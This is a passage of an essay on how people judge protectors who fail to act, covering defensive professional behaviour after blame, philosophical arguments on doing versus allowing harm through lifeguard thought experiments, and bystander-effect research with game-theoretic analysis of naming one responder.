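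The doctors were describing their own behaviour during a political fight over malpractice law, and many wanted the law changed, so they had a reason to exaggerate. Extra tests can also bring in money. Giving up trauma surgery fits the prediction less well than it seems to, because patients sue surgeons for operations that go wrong as well as for failing to operate.

### Care applications after the death of Baby P

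Peter Connelly, known in the press as Baby P, died in north London in August 2007, aged 17 months, after months of abuse. Social workers, doctors and police had seen him about 60 times. When the trial of the adults in his home ended in November 2008, much of the public anger fell on the professionals. More than a million people signed a petition in the *Sun* newspaper demanding that social workers lose their jobs, and the children's minister had the council's director of children's services removed.

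Councils then asked courts to take more children into care, as we would expect if protectors respond to blame for inaction. According to Cafcass, which represents children in English family courts, councils made about 6,500 applications in the year to March 2009 and about 8,800 the following year.

Part of this rise was probably a recovery from an unusual dip. In spring 2008, the government raised the court fee for these applications from £150 to several thousand pounds and required councils to complete new steps before going to court. Applications fell that summer, so the year before the surge is a misleading baseline. Applications also kept rising long after news coverage of the case had faded, to more than 14,000 in the year to March 2017, which one scandal can hardly explain. Neighbours and teachers may also have reported more families, giving councils more cases to act on even if their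 threshold for acting stayed the same.

It is harder to tell whether the extra applications were a mistake. Social workers might have been leaving too many children in danger before, and they might have realized this after Peter's death. If fear of blame had led them to apply too readily, more of the additional applications should have been unnecessary. Cafcass asked the guardians who represented children in applications from the weeks after the trial, and most thought the council had been right to apply. Some thought it should have applied sooner. Guardians face much the same criticism as social workers if a child dies, so they aren't neutral, but their answers are evidence against the idea that the surge was mainly defensive.

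There is better evidence that fear of blame leads professionals to keep records defensively. Eileen Munro's review of child protection, which the government commissioned in 2010, concluded that anxiety about blame had encouraged professionals to follow procedures and keep records at the expense of time with families. But the government had required much of this recording before the Baby P case, and records also help police, doctors and social workers to share what they know.

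### Monitors that raise false alarms

Patient monitors also need an alarm threshold, which is often set very low. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, reported in 2013 that an estimated 85% to 99% of alarms needed no response from staff. Manufacturers have reason to prefer a device that beeps too often to one that stays silent while a patient's heart stops.

This is weak evidence of defensiveness, because a low threshold can be right. If missing a cardiac arrest is a thousand times worse than a needless beep, an alarm should sound when the risk reaches about one in a thousand, and almost all the alarms will be false. The calculation changes once nurses start ignoring alarms, because each false one then makes them a little slower to respond to a real one, and the manufacturer mostly doesn't bear that harm.

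Banks are a clearer case, because the law gives them a duty to watch for money laundering and fines them for failing to report it. In a model by the economist Előd Takáts, fines that are too high lead banks to report transactions that are hardly suspicious, and investigators can no longer pick out the reports that matter. He found American data consistent with this, although a bank might also report more because criminals are moving more money or because its software has improved. He proposed reducing the fines and charging banks a fee for each report.

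## Whether letting harm happen can be as wrong as causing it

Heavy blame for inaction may push protectors to act too often, but those who fail to act might still deserve it. The experiments can't settle whether the blame is deserved, because they show how people judge acts and omissions, not whether those judgments are right. Philosophers treat this as a question about the difference between doing harm and allowing it.

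James Rachels published the best-known example in 1975. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes it, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to drown his own cousin, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels expected readers to agree that Smith behaved no worse than Jones, and concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die.

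To apply this to lifeguards, suppose a boy swims alone every morning at a pool with one lifeguard, and a man who will inherit the boy's money offers the lifeguard a bribe to drown him. In one version, the lifeguard, Claire, takes the bribe and holds the boy under until he drowns. In another, the lifeguard, Helen, takes the bribe and is walking over to drown him when he gets a cramp and sinks. There is a life ring at her feet, but she watches until he is dead.

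The argument that Helen's conduct is as wrong as Claire's has three premises:

1. Helen had a positive duty to the boy, meaning a duty to do something for him.
2. That duty was as strict as her negative duty, the duty not to harm him.
3. Claire and Helen had the same intention, doing the right thing would have cost them equally little, and the boy died in both cases.

If all three are true, it is hard to see what could make Claire's conduct worse.

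### Helen's duty and the matching of the two cases

Almost everyone would accept that Helen had a duty to save the boy, since she had taken a job protecting swimmers. A critic could reply that she owed this duty to the company that hired her, and that the boy had no contract with her. Letting him drown would break a promise to her employer, but would wrong the boy no more than a sunbather's inaction would. But suppose the company had phoned that morning and told her not to bother with rescues. She would no longer be breaking a promise to the company, but the boy would still have gone into the water relying on her.

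Matching the two cases is harder. A rescue usually takes effort, while refraining from drowning somebody takes none, so Helen needs a life ring at her feet. Nobody else can be at the pool either, or she might have hoped that someone else would go in.

Scott Hill found another mismatch in Rachels's pair. Jones could kill his cousin or let him die, but Smith had no chance to merely let him die. Hill adds a third man, who finds his cousin drowning and chooses to kill him. Hill thinks this man behaves worse than both Smith and Jones. In the lifeguard version, Helen would see the boy sinking and jump in to hold him down. Some people will agree with Hill that this is worse than watching. But jumping in also makes the boy's death more certain and suggests that she wants it more, so these people may not be reacting to the killing itself.

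### Whether a duty to protect can be as strict as a duty not to harm

The premise about strictness is the most controversial. Rachels, in *Killing and Starving to Death*, argues that letting people die is just as bad as killing them, even when they are strangers we could have saved from starvation by giving money. If he is right, Helen's job makes no difference to the argument, because a sunbather who deliberately watched the boy drown would be as bad as Claire. The argument about protectors needs only the weaker claim that some people have taken on a duty as strict as the duty not to harm.

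Philippa Foot and Warren Quinn both held that duties not to harm are generally stricter than duties to help, because negative rights, which are rights against interference, are stronger than positive rights, which are rights to help. Quinn argued that your body belongs to you only if your right against harm is this strong. If others could kill you whenever they stood to gain more than you would lose, your body would in effect belong to the community.

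Fiona Woollard's book *Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015) adds that people also need permission to allow harm. Without it, your body and belongings wouldn't really be yours, because anyone in need could make demands on them. Helen gave up much of this permission for the length of her shift when she took the job. But the boy's right not to be drowned never depended on anybody's job. Her role therefore weakens only one of Woollard's two reasons for treating acts and omissions differently.

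Kamm, in *Action, Omission, and the Stringency of Duties*, suggests that even duties people take on by contract may be less strict than duties not to harm. Claire takes away a life that the boy would have had without her, while Helen denies him a life that he could have had only with her help. Kamm thinks this difference can remain even when the victim has a right to the help.

### Danger to the lifeguard

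Kamm proposes testing how strict a duty is by asking how much someone must put up with to fulfil it. We may be obliged to drive down a very dangerous road if we would run somebody over on the safe one. But if the dangerous road is the only way to reach a dying person, the danger may excuse us from going.

To apply this test to a protector, suppose Helen is a lifeguard who has taken no bribe and sees the boy in a rip current. If she goes in, she has a one in five chance of drowning. Lifeguards have to accept more danger than other people on the beach, but most people would probably excuse her for staying ashore and calling a boat. Now suppose Helen is caught in the current herself and has the same one in five chance of drowning unless she pushes the boy under and uses him as a float. She must not do it. So the same risk to her life excuses the omission but not the act, even though she is the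 boy's designated protector.

The size of this difference depends on what the protector agreed to. A bodyguard may have promised to step in front of a bullet, so danger excuses him much less than it excuses a lifeguard. Few jobs require that much, and someone who takes a job with ordinary risks hasn't agreed to a duty as strict as the duty not to kill.

### Two children in trouble

If two children are drowning at opposite ends of the pool and Helen can reach only one, she does nothing wrong by letting the other drown. But it would be wrong for her to drown a child, even if that were the only way to save another. If there are three children, she may leave one to save the other two, but she may not push one under to save them.

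The legal philosopher Michael Moore used a similar pair, with babies and a rope, as evidence that negative duties are stricter. Kamm accepts his conclusion but thinks the evidence is weaker than it seems. Someone who saves two children instead of one hasn't overridden her duty to rescue, because she is fulfilling it as far as she can. The rip current case avoids this problem, since staying ashore saves only Helen.

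Many people think that a father may save his own daughter instead of two children he doesn't know, so his role can matter more than the number of children saved when every option is a rescue. But hardly anyone thinks that he may drown someone else's child to save her.

### Equally wrong without an equally strict duty

The claim about strictness is therefore probably false for most protectors. But Helen's conduct could still be as wrong as Claire's, because how strict a duty is and how bad it is to break it are different questions.

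Quinn's example is the right to keep people out of your home. The police need less justification than a neighbour does to come in without your permission. But when the police break in without any justification, they behave at least as badly as a neighbour who does the same. Quinn thought blame for violating a right depends much more on motive and expected harm than on how easily other considerations can override the right. Helen watched the boy die because she wanted money, so she had no excuse that a stricter duty would have ruled out. A difference in strictness matters only when the protector has some defence.

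Kamm thinks a driver who runs someone over while rushing five friends to hospital breaks a stricter duty than someone who refuses to save a life because he will profit from the death. But she thinks the second person shows a worse character, and that his refusal is in some sense more objectionable.

Even so, Kamm thinks killing is worse in a pair like Rachels's. She thinks we could make someone who tried to drown a child suffer a loss as great as the one he threatened, if that would still save the child, but couldn't demand as much of someone who only let the child drown. If the boy could survive only by receiving Claire's heart, Kamm would allow us to take it. She would not allow us to take the heart of an ordinary person who had only watched.

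Helen's case is less clear, because the boy already had a claim on her help. But even if we should spare Helen, that may not show she behaved better, because what people owe their victims often doesn't match how badly they behaved. Someone who carelessly breaks your vase owes you its price, while someone who throws a brick at it out of spite and misses owes you nothing for the vase.

Shelly Kagan objected that a factor can matter in some cases without mattering in all of them, so if Smith and Jones are equally bad, it doesn't follow that killing and letting die are always equivalent. The bribe might make Claire and Helen so bad that any difference between them is hard to see.

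### Three readings of the experiments

In Haidt and Baron's experiments, the act-omission gap was smaller when the person had more responsibility for the victim. Baron adds that when a seller knew a car might have a fault, people judged his silence worse if the buyer was a friend than if the buyer was a stranger, but judged a lie almost equally bad in both cases. At least three moral views fit this pattern. People may be wrong about strangers, right about both strangers and friends, or treating a protector's silence as a kind of harmful act.

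Baron thinks people are right to condemn the friend's silence but too lenient about the stranger's. He argues that the moral advice we have reason to follow comes from concern for everyone's interests, which gives us no reason to distinguish between ways of producing the same result. His exception for lines of authority doesn't excuse the seller, because he finds it hard to see which useful system would suffer if sellers told strangers about faults. The seller can also prevent the harm more easily than anyone else.

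Spranca and colleagues compare the mistake to that of a student who learns that the area of a parallelogram is its base times its height, then uses the same formula for a trapezoid. People learn the rule that causing harm is worse than letting it happen. The rule fits the usual case, in which the act comes from a worse intention, but people also apply it when the intentions are the same.

This view is persuasive about the car, but it also removes any basic objection to drowning one child to save two. Baron could say that allowing lifeguards to do this would have terrible effects, since nobody would go swimming, but most people think it would be wrong even if nobody found out. Jeff McMahan, who has defended the distinction between killing and letting die against some objections, is drawn to Baron's side here. He finds it hard to believe that how someone acts on a single occasion could matter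 more than a whole life that would otherwise be lost.

If people are mistaken to judge strangers less harshly for letting harm happen than for causing it, something about friends and bosses must help them avoid that mistake. The focus on outcomes that Haidt and Baron suggested can't fully explain this, because the faulty car is as dangerous to a stranger as to a friend. Betrayal could count as an extra bad outcome, but then the role would matter because of what friends owe each other.

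The way researchers ask the question can also make people focus on outcomes. Bartels (2008) found that when people judged doing harm and allowing greater harm side by side, their approval depended on the total harm but not on whether the harm was done or allowed. This can't by itself explain why the gap between acts and omissions differed for friends and strangers in Haidt and Baron's study, because participants judged both acts and omissions in each case. A better test of whether roles make people focus on outcomes would ask whether a lifeguard may drown one child to save two. If they do, people should allow it more often for her than for a sunbather, but it seems more likely that they would be especially horrified.

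People could instead be right in both cases. Everyone has a duty not to lie about the car, but a friend also has a duty to volunteer what he knows, so friendship should affect ratings of silence much more than ratings of lying. Baron describes this pattern. It also fits the view, which Willemsen and colleagues attribute to Hamilton and Sanders, that each role has its own norms and the same behaviour can violate one person's norms but not another's.

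People's judgments about the stranger are hard to defend, because they imply that it is acceptable for him to keep quiet about a fault that could hurt someone. Views about who owes help also vary between cultures. Baron and Joan Miller asked American and Indian students about a person who could donate bone marrow. The Indian students were more likely to think that he had to donate, even to a stranger on the other side of the world. The Americans thought his obligation grew considerably when the patient was his cousin, while family ties made less difference to the Indians. They can't all be right about what everyone owes strangers and cousins, unless such duties depend on local customs. A lifeguard's duty is easier to defend because she agreed to it.

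**Withdrawn protection as harm.** The last possibility is that breaking a promise to protect someone counts as harming them. Helen would then have drowned the boy, and there would be no omission to treat leniently. Foot gave some support to the general idea that people can do things by not acting. She wrote that an actor who doesn't turn up spoils the performance rather than merely allowing it to be spoiled.

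An actor who stays at home spoils the performance because a performance consists of what the actors do. A drowning doesn't consist of anything the lifeguard does, so a lifeguard who fails to act is more like a plumber who takes your money and never comes. She has broken an obligation, but she hasn't caused the harm.

McMahan (1993), in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, offers a more exact test. Someone who removes protection merely allows the harm if she provided the protection herself and it either still needed something more from her or hadn't yet begun to work. Otherwise she does the harm. In one of his examples, a firefighter puts a net under a person who has jumped from a burning building, and the person's enemy pulls it away, which is killing. If Helen starts towing the boy to the side and lets go halfway, she lets him die, because she withdraws her own help while it still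 depends on her. Kamm reaches the same result and adds that letting someone die in this way is wrong if you had a duty to save them.

Woollard's account leaves a little more room for the idea. She thinks a missing barrier can be part of what harms someone if the barrier belonged to them. Taking a boy's own life jacket would count. Helen owes the boy her help, but her help isn't his property the way a life jacket is. *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015), a review of the book, objects that her account seems to miss some clear cases of doing harm, which is a reason for caution about applying it to unclear ones.

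Calling Helen's omission a killing also risks circular reasoning. Persson and Savulescu (2005), in *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid*, discuss a mother who doesn't feed her baby. Many people say that she killed it. McMahan thinks they say so because she had a duty to feed the baby and what she did was terribly wrong, and Persson and Savulescu agree. Judith Jarvis Thomson disagrees. She holds that you let a patient die only if you were at liberty to behave as you did, so on her view the mother didn't let her baby die. But if we call the mother's conduct killing because it was wrong, we can't then use the fact that it was killing to explain why it was wrong.

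In 2008, Fiery Cushman and colleagues reported some evidence that moral judgments affect whether people describe behaviour as doing or allowing. Participants who said that a lifeguard "killed" a child might therefore only have been expressing how strongly they condemned her.

In some cases, though, a protector's failure includes doing harm. If a strong swimmer is about to go in and Helen waves him away, saying she has it under control, she removes help that would have come from someone else. Kamm thinks someone who stops a rescuer in this way kills the victim.

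Reliance makes some other cases harder to classify. Suppose the boy's mother went for coffee because she saw Helen in the lifeguard's chair. If Helen took the chair intending to let him drown, she removed his mother's protection by taking it. If she meant to do her job and changed her mind later, the closest philosophical example is someone who poisoned a teapot earlier and can still warn the person who will drink from it. Nathan Hanna thinks the poisoner must give that warning even if it means failing to save five other people from drowning, but may not run over an innocent person to get there in time. On this view, the poisoner's duty is stricter than an ordinary duty to rescue but less strict than the duty not to kill. Helen's duty may be similar, although taking a lifeguard's chair in good faith is very different from poisoning tea.

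The view that a lifeguard's role creates a real duty needs the fewest doubtful assumptions. It can hold even if Helen killed no one, and it doesn't make lying and silence equivalent for everybody. Baron could still be right about the stranger selling the car.

### Careless protectors

Comparing Claire and Helen is useful because their intentions match, but they are a poor guide to real failures. Most real failures by protectors are probably negligent, meaning the protector took less care than she should have, though there seems to be no good count of these failures by intention.

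Comparing Ruth, the texting lifeguard, with Claire would therefore be a mistake, because they differ in intention as well as in whether they acted. The following invented blame ratings, out of 100, show how this comparison can mislead. The boy dies in every case.

| The lifeguard's state of mind | Act | Omission |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the boy to die | Holds him under: 100 | Watches him drown: 95 |
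| Careless | Knocks him in while texting: 60 | Misses him while texting: 55 |

Missing the boy and holding him under differ by 45 points, but only 5 of those points come from the difference between acting and not acting. The other 40 come from intention, which people have good reason to care about. Comparing these two cases could therefore make people seem more lenient about omissions than they are.

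People could make the same mistake about the professionals who saw Peter Connelly before he died. They didn't want him to die, so it would be unfair to compare them with the adults who abused him. A doctor who missed his injuries is more like a doctor who carelessly gives a child the wrong dose of a drug.

Philosophers' definitions often exclude careless protectors. On Persson and Savulescu's account, you let something happen only if you know you can prevent it and decide not to. Ruth never saw the boy, so on this definition she didn't let him drown. Kamm, following Moore, treats an omission as something the person willed, which doesn't describe Ruth's failure to notice him either. Arguments about Smith and Jones therefore don't easily apply to her.

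*There's No Such Thing as Affirmative Duty* (Abraham and Kendrick, 2019) makes a legal argument that suits Ruth better. In American tort law, which governs compensation for injuries, an affirmative duty is a duty to act for someone else's benefit. Abraham and Kendrick argue that the duties arising from relationships, from earlier risky conduct and from preventing others from helping involve ordinary negligence. A driver who doesn't brake has also failed to do something, but we say that he hit the pedestrian and ask whether he drove carefully. Guarding a pool is also an activity that people can do carelessly, and much of doing it carefully is watching.

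The premise about strictness is also easier to defend in cases of carelessness. Nobody has to take every possible precaution against knocking into people, and a lifeguard doesn't have to watch every swimmer every second. Both duties require only reasonable care, which depends partly on how burdensome it would be to be more careful. Putting her phone away would have prevented the harm whether Ruth let it happen or caused it by knocking the boy in.

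A fair comparison has to match the amount of carelessness as well as its kind. Ten minutes of texting is worse than one clumsy step, so people might reasonably blame a lifeguard more for missing a child while texting than for stumbling into one. That would look like a reversed gap, but it would come from how careless she was. The cases should also match in when the carelessness began. A lifeguard who drinks at lunch and falls asleep in her chair can't prevent anything while she is asleep. She did wrong by drinking before her shift, so the matching case is a driver who drinks at lunch and then hits someone.

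## Naming one responder among many bystanders

Ruth was the lifeguard on shift, so nobody at the pool had to work out whose job it was to watch the boy. In most emergencies, several people are present and none of them is assigned to help. Each may feel less need to act because the others could, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility.

A common remedy for bystander inaction is to name one person to act. A rescuer points at a stranger and tells her to call an ambulance, or a group of parents picks one adult to watch the pool. The named person then resembles a designated protector in several ways, though she had no special duty before. But the others may take this as permission to do nothing, so whether naming helps the victim depends on how reliable the named person is and how well the group would have done if no one had been named.

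### The seizure experiment

In 1964, a man murdered Kitty Genovese near her home in New York, and the *New York Times* reported that 38 people had watched from their apartments without helping. Later researchers have questioned that account, but it prompted the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané to test whether having more witnesses makes each one less likely to help.

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) put students in separate rooms with headphones and a microphone, supposedly to discuss college life over an intercom. All the other voices were recordings. In one, a student mentioned that he was prone to seizures. On his next turn, he began to stammer, asked for help, said he was going to die, choked and went silent. Only one microphone worked at a time, so nobody could ask the others what they were doing. The researchers timed how long each student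 took to leave the room and report the seizure.

The main comparison covered 52 women. The table gives the share who went for help before the victim's voice cut out, grouped by how many people they thought were listening. The last column estimates the chance that at least one person in a real group of that size would have gone, using Darley and Latané's formula 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ, where P is the probability that each person acts and n is the number of people.

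| Listeners, including the participant | Each person's chance of acting | Chance that at least one acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 62% | 86% |
| 5 | 31% | 84% |

Each person was much less likely to help when she thought four others could hear. With five listeners, the victim was about as likely to have help by the end of the seizure as with one, but he would have waited longer for it. The researchers estimated that after 45 seconds, the chance that someone had gone for help was about 50% with one listener and zero with five. Everyone who thought she was the only listener eventually went for help, compared with 62% of those who thought four others could hear.

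Darley and Latané suggested that a person might hold back because the responsibility and any blame for doing nothing are shared, and because somebody else may already be helping. The participants themselves said that the other listeners had made no difference to them.

The students who stayed in their rooms did not seem indifferent. Many had trembling hands, and they often asked whether the victim was all right. The researchers thought these students were still deciding whether to help. Of 65 students who filled in a checklist afterwards, 18 said they hadn't known what to do and 26 said they hadn't known exactly what was happening. Someone that unsure might respond well to a simple instruction.

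One version of the experiment included a man who said he was a premedical student with experience in emergency wards. If people leave an emergency to whoever seems best qualified, his presence should have slowed them down. All five women who heard him went for help before the victim fell silent, and they went no more slowly than the others. But five people are too few to rule out an effect, and telling an experimenter in the corridor took no medical skill.

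### Whether a crowd leaves the victim without help

The finding has held up, though its size depends on the situation. In *The Bystander-Effect*, Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011) pooled 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and estimated that the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation (g = −0.35). The effect was weaker when the situation seemed dangerous, when a perpetrator was present, when the bystanders knew each other, and when the other bystanders were genuine participants rather than actors told to do nothing.

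In an earlier experiment by Peter Fischer and colleagues, having another person present reduced helping far less when the danger was greater. The Psychologist reports that when a small, skinny man became violent towards a woman, 50% of participants who were alone went to help her, compared with 6% of those who were with someone else. When the man was large, the figures were 44% and 40%. Fischer later attributed this to people recognising dangerous situations as emergencies faster. People may also not want to face a large man alone, so company makes helping more attractive.

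Some of the best evidence on real emergencies comes from street cameras. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. At least one bystander intervened in 91% of them, for example by making calming gestures, pulling an aggressor away or comforting the victim. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and almost four intervened. Each additional bystander raised the odds that somebody would help by 10%.

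The researchers counted everyone except the two people in the conflict as a bystander, which would include their friends. All the footage came from city centres, and some of the bystanders had probably been drinking. The study also couldn't tell whether each person would have been more likely to help alone, so it doesn't contradict Darley and Latané. If four of 16 people step in, the victim gets help even though the other 12 do nothing.

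Whether bystanders can see one another also matters. Stalder (2008), in *Revisiting the issue of safety in numbers*, corrected a small error in a 1981 review by Latané and Steve Nida. When bystanders knew about each other but couldn't see or talk to each other, as in the seizure study, victims were more likely to get help from a group than from one person (89% against 82%). In experiments with real groups whose members could see each other, victims were less likely to get help from a pair than from one person (51% against 61%).

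People who can see each other may be afraid of looking foolish, or may take everyone else's calm as evidence that nothing is wrong. Neither happens when they are in separate rooms. Stalder cautions that the two sets of experiments may have differed in other ways. Still, the comparison suggests that naming someone could do more than assign responsibility, because a rescuer who points at a stranger and shouts for an ambulance also tells the whole crowd that there is an emergency.

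### Experiments that single someone out

In the summer of 1972, Thomas Moriarty tested on a New York beach whether people are more likely to protect a stranger's belongings if the owner has asked them to. A member of his team left a portable radio on a blanket near another beachgoer and walked away, and a second member then stole it. Posner (2020), writing in a student newspaper, reports that four of 20 onlookers intervened when nobody had asked them to keep watch. The psychologist Robert Cialdini reports in his book *Influence* that 19 of 20 intervened when they had agreed to watch.

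Moriarty (1975), in *Crime, Commitment, and the Responsive Bystander*, reports that people who had agreed to watch a stranger's belongings were more likely to notice a theft and, if they noticed it, more likely to stop it. A short exchange between strangers thus seems to have created both of a lifeguard's duties, to watch and to respond. In a second experiment, in which someone stole a suitcase in a self-service cafeteria, people who had agreed were again more likely to stop the thief.

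Moriarty thought that a prior commitment simplifies the decision for a person who would otherwise be torn. This explanation differs from diffusion of responsibility, and a later series of staged thefts supports it. Austin (1979), in *Sex Differences in Bystander Intervention in a Theft*, used students sitting alone in a corridor, usually reading. They had nobody to pass the responsibility to, yet a pretest showed that they wouldn't intervene unless they had agreed beforehand to watch the victim's things. Agreement may therefore give even a lone bystander a reason to act that they would otherwise lack.

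These requests were also fairly private. Other people on the beach might not have heard the owner ask his neighbour to watch the radio, in which case they had no reason to stop looking out for it. A private request can raise one person's chance of acting without lowering anybody else's. Pointing at someone in front of a crowd is riskier, because everyone else can see that the job has been assigned.

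In *Who's in Charge Here?*, Baumeister, Chesner and colleagues (1988) made some participants leaders and others subordinates for a group task, and everyone in the group knew who held which position. They then staged a choking fit. The leaders were quite likely to help, while the subordinates generally didn't. Nobody had told the leaders to deal with medical emergencies, so they apparently thought that being in charge of the task made them responsible for whatever happened during it.

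This result is encouraging for anyone who wants a group to have a default responder. But it is unclear whether the subordinates held back because they had a leader or because they were in a group, since people in leaderless groups often hold back too. An experiment would have to compare them with members of a leaderless group of the same size to find out. This matters for victims because a leader who helps more is less useful if she makes four other people help less.

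Patrick Markey (2000) had someone enter Yahoo! chat rooms and ask how to look at another user's profile, addressing either the whole room or one user by name. According to the paper's abstract, help took longer to arrive in larger groups, but naming someone made it arrive sooner and nearly removed the effect of group size.

Fatkin and Lansdown (2017), in *[Insert name here]*, had 176 students send a Facebook message to one, three, six or nine friends asking them to fill in a survey. Half of the messages greeted the friends by name and half just said hello. The messages went to 471 friends. Of those greeted by name, 23% completed the survey, compared with 12% of the others.

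The names made hardly any difference when a message went to one person (21% against 19%), but a large one when it went to six (20% against 6%). This could mean that names counteract diffusion of responsibility, but the pattern may be chance, because the researchers found no significant interaction between names and group size. The evidence is also weaker than 471 separate people would provide, because friends who received the same message weren't independent of each other.

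The messages named every recipient, so they didn't single anyone out. If the effect is real, a person may be able to make each member of a group feel addressed without excusing the others. An organiser who needs one volunteer could write to "Anna, Ben, Chloe and Dev" instead of "all", and would still have four people who might reply.

### The volunteer's dilemma

Game theory can be used to work out when it is worth naming one person. In the volunteer's dilemma, which the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described in 1985, any one of n people can give everyone a benefit b by accepting a smaller burden c. If nobody does, nobody benefits. For bystanders, the benefit might be the relief of knowing that somebody has called an ambulance, and the burden is the trouble of making the call.

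Suppose that everyone chooses in the same way and each person stays passive with probability q. Someone who acts gets b − c for certain. Someone who stays passive gets b unless all of the n − 1 others are passive too, so she expects b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹). People will be willing to leave it to chance only if these are equal:

b − c = b(1 − qⁿ⁻¹), so qⁿ⁻¹ = c/b and q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)).

The probability that all n people are passive is qⁿ = (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). The table uses c/b = 0.2, meaning that the burden of making the call is a fifth of each person's benefit from somebody making it. The last column shows how reliable a named person must be for naming to help if everybody else then does nothing.

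| People | Each stays passive | Nobody acts | Named person must act more often than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 4% | 96% |
| 3 | 45% | 9% | 91% |
| 5 | 67% | 13% | 87% |
| 10 | 84% | 17% | 83% |

As the group grows, the chance that nobody acts approaches 20%, so the reliability required of a named person falls, but never below 80% with these costs. The required reliability depends much more on the cost of helping. If the cost is half the benefit, five people will all do nothing 42% of the time, and a named person needs to act only 58% of the time to improve on the group. If the cost is a twentieth of the benefit, she has to act about 98% of the time, because someone in the group almost always helps anyway.

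In the same model, naming could work even if the named person feels no new duty. If she expects the other four to do nothing, she is better off calling, which gives her b − c rather than nothing. If the others expect her to call, they are better off doing nothing, so both expectations prove correct. The named person gets b − c, which is all that anyone could expect in the original game, and the others now get the full b. On this view, naming mainly settles which of the five will call. If she failed to call, it would be for a reason outside the model, such as not hearing, panicking or having no phone signal.

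With five people, the model implies that each acts 33% of the time, close to the 31% in Darley and Latané's seizure study. The match is partly luck, because the cost of a fifth was an arbitrary choice. With the same cost, the model implies that each member of a pair acts 80% of the time, but the figure in the study was 62%.

A bigger problem for the volunteer's dilemma is that it predicts larger groups will fail more often, and studies have found the opposite. Stalder found that among separated bystanders the chance of help rose with group size, and Philpot and colleagues found the same for street conflicts. When Jacob Goeree, Charles Holt and Angela Smith tested the game in a laboratory with money at stake, individuals volunteered less in larger groups, but the groups failed less often. People seem to leave things to others less than selfish calculation would suggest.

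Stalder's figures give a rough threshold without the model. When bystanders were separated, someone in the group helped 89% of the time, while people who were alone helped 82% of the time. If a named person behaves like someone who is alone, and everyone else stands down, naming her slightly lowers the chance that anyone helps. When bystanders could see each other, someone in a pair helped only 51% of the time, compared with 61% for people who were alone. On the same assumption, naming one of the pair would raise the chance of help even if the other then did nothing. Naming therefore looks most useful when bystanders can see each other, which is also when it is easiest to do.

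These thresholds apply when nobody else acts once one person is named. If each of the other four people in the model still acts 10% of the time, the named person has to act more than 80% of the time, rather than 87%, for naming to help. If they act 20% of the time, the threshold is 67%. If naming doesn't discourage them at all, any increase in the named person's chance of acting raises the chance that someone acts.

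### Ambulance calls and water watchers

First-aid instructors commonly teach rescuers to ask one particular bystander for help. Suppose a man collapses at a bus stop where six people are waiting. One of them, Nadia, starts chest compressions, points at Tom and says, "You in the green coat, call an ambulance and tell me when they're coming." Cialdini similarly advises victims in a crowd to choose one person, describe him so that he knows they mean him, and tell him exactly what to do.

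Naming Tom addresses most of the reasons the students in the seizure study stayed in their rooms. He no longer has to decide whether this is an emergency, what to do about it or whether somebody else is already doing it. Naming him also saves time, which the volunteer's dilemma does not account for. In the seizure study, people took an average of 52 seconds to act when they thought they were alone and 166 seconds when they thought four others were present. A slightly less reliable caller might still be better for the man on the ground if he calls two minutes earlier.

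Nadia can also give the other four something to do. She can send one to find a defibrillator, the device that restarts a heart with an electric shock, and another to wave down the ambulance. Without instructions, three of them might call the ambulance service and none might look for a defibrillator. If she gives each person a separate job, nobody has to stand down, although she now depends on several people who might each fail.

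At swimming parties, the problem starts before anyone knows there is an emergency. Ten parents may be sitting near the water, each assuming that others are watching. Safety campaigners therefore advise them to appoint a "water watcher", an adult who does nothing but watch the children for a short turn, often about 15 minutes, and then hands over to someone else. Safe Kids Worldwide, an American charity, produces a card for the watcher to carry. The card shows the other parents who is watching, and passing it on marks the end of each turn.

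The case for naming someone is stronger at the pool than at the bus stop. Calling an ambulance is quick and somebody will usually do it, but watching a pool for an hour is dull, and a crowd does it badly. Suppose that each of the ten parents independently looks at the water 5% of the time. The chance that nobody is looking at any moment is 0.95 to the power 10, or about 60%. A single watcher who looks 80% of the time reduces that to 20%, even if the other nine never look. She would have to look less than 40% of the time to be worse than the group.

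The figure for ten parents is probably worse than 40%, because the same things, such as food arriving, can distract them all at once. Moriarty found that people who had agreed to watch were more likely to notice the theft, which suggests that agreeing to watch would improve a parent's attention as well as her response, though a beach radio is easier to watch than eight children in a pool.

### When the named person fails

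Naming one person makes the whole arrangement depend on that person. Tom may not have realised that Nadia meant him, he may not speak the language, or his phone may be dead. If he says nothing, the other four will assume that the ambulance is on its way, whereas without a named caller they would at least have kept wondering whether anyone had called. Nadia is too busy with the chest compressions to check.

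Asking Tom to report back makes his failure much less dangerous because others can see it. If Nadia hears nothing after a few seconds, she can point at someone else. Similarly, in medical teams, the person who receives an instruction repeats it aloud and then says when it is done. A water watcher who gets up to answer the door should hand her card to the next adult and wait until they have taken it. Putting it down on a table is dangerous because the other parents will still think someone is watching.

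Naming a backup as well as Tom helps even if she isn't very reliable. If Tom calls 80% of the time, naming only him is worse than naming no one, since the five people in the model succeed 87% of the time when left alone. A backup who acts 80% of the time when Tom fails raises the chance of a call to 96%, and one who acts half the time raises it to 90%. Naming both is better than naming no one as long as the backup acts more than about a third of the time when Tom fails, which is about how often each member of the unnamed group would act.

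Naming a backup can reproduce the original problem, however, if each person leaves the job to the other. Nadia could avoid this by saying who goes first and when the other should step in: "Tom, call an ambulance. You with the rucksack, if he isn't talking to them in ten seconds, you call." The woman with the rucksack then has to watch Tom and knows when to take over. Two parents who have both been told to "keep an eye on the pool" don't know when one should take over from the other.

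A backup also has to be unlikely to fail for the same reason as the first person. If Tom has no signal at the bus stop, his friend on the same network may have none either. Two water watchers who sit together will probably distract each other by talking. Seating them at opposite ends of the pool would be better, even if it makes their turns more boring.

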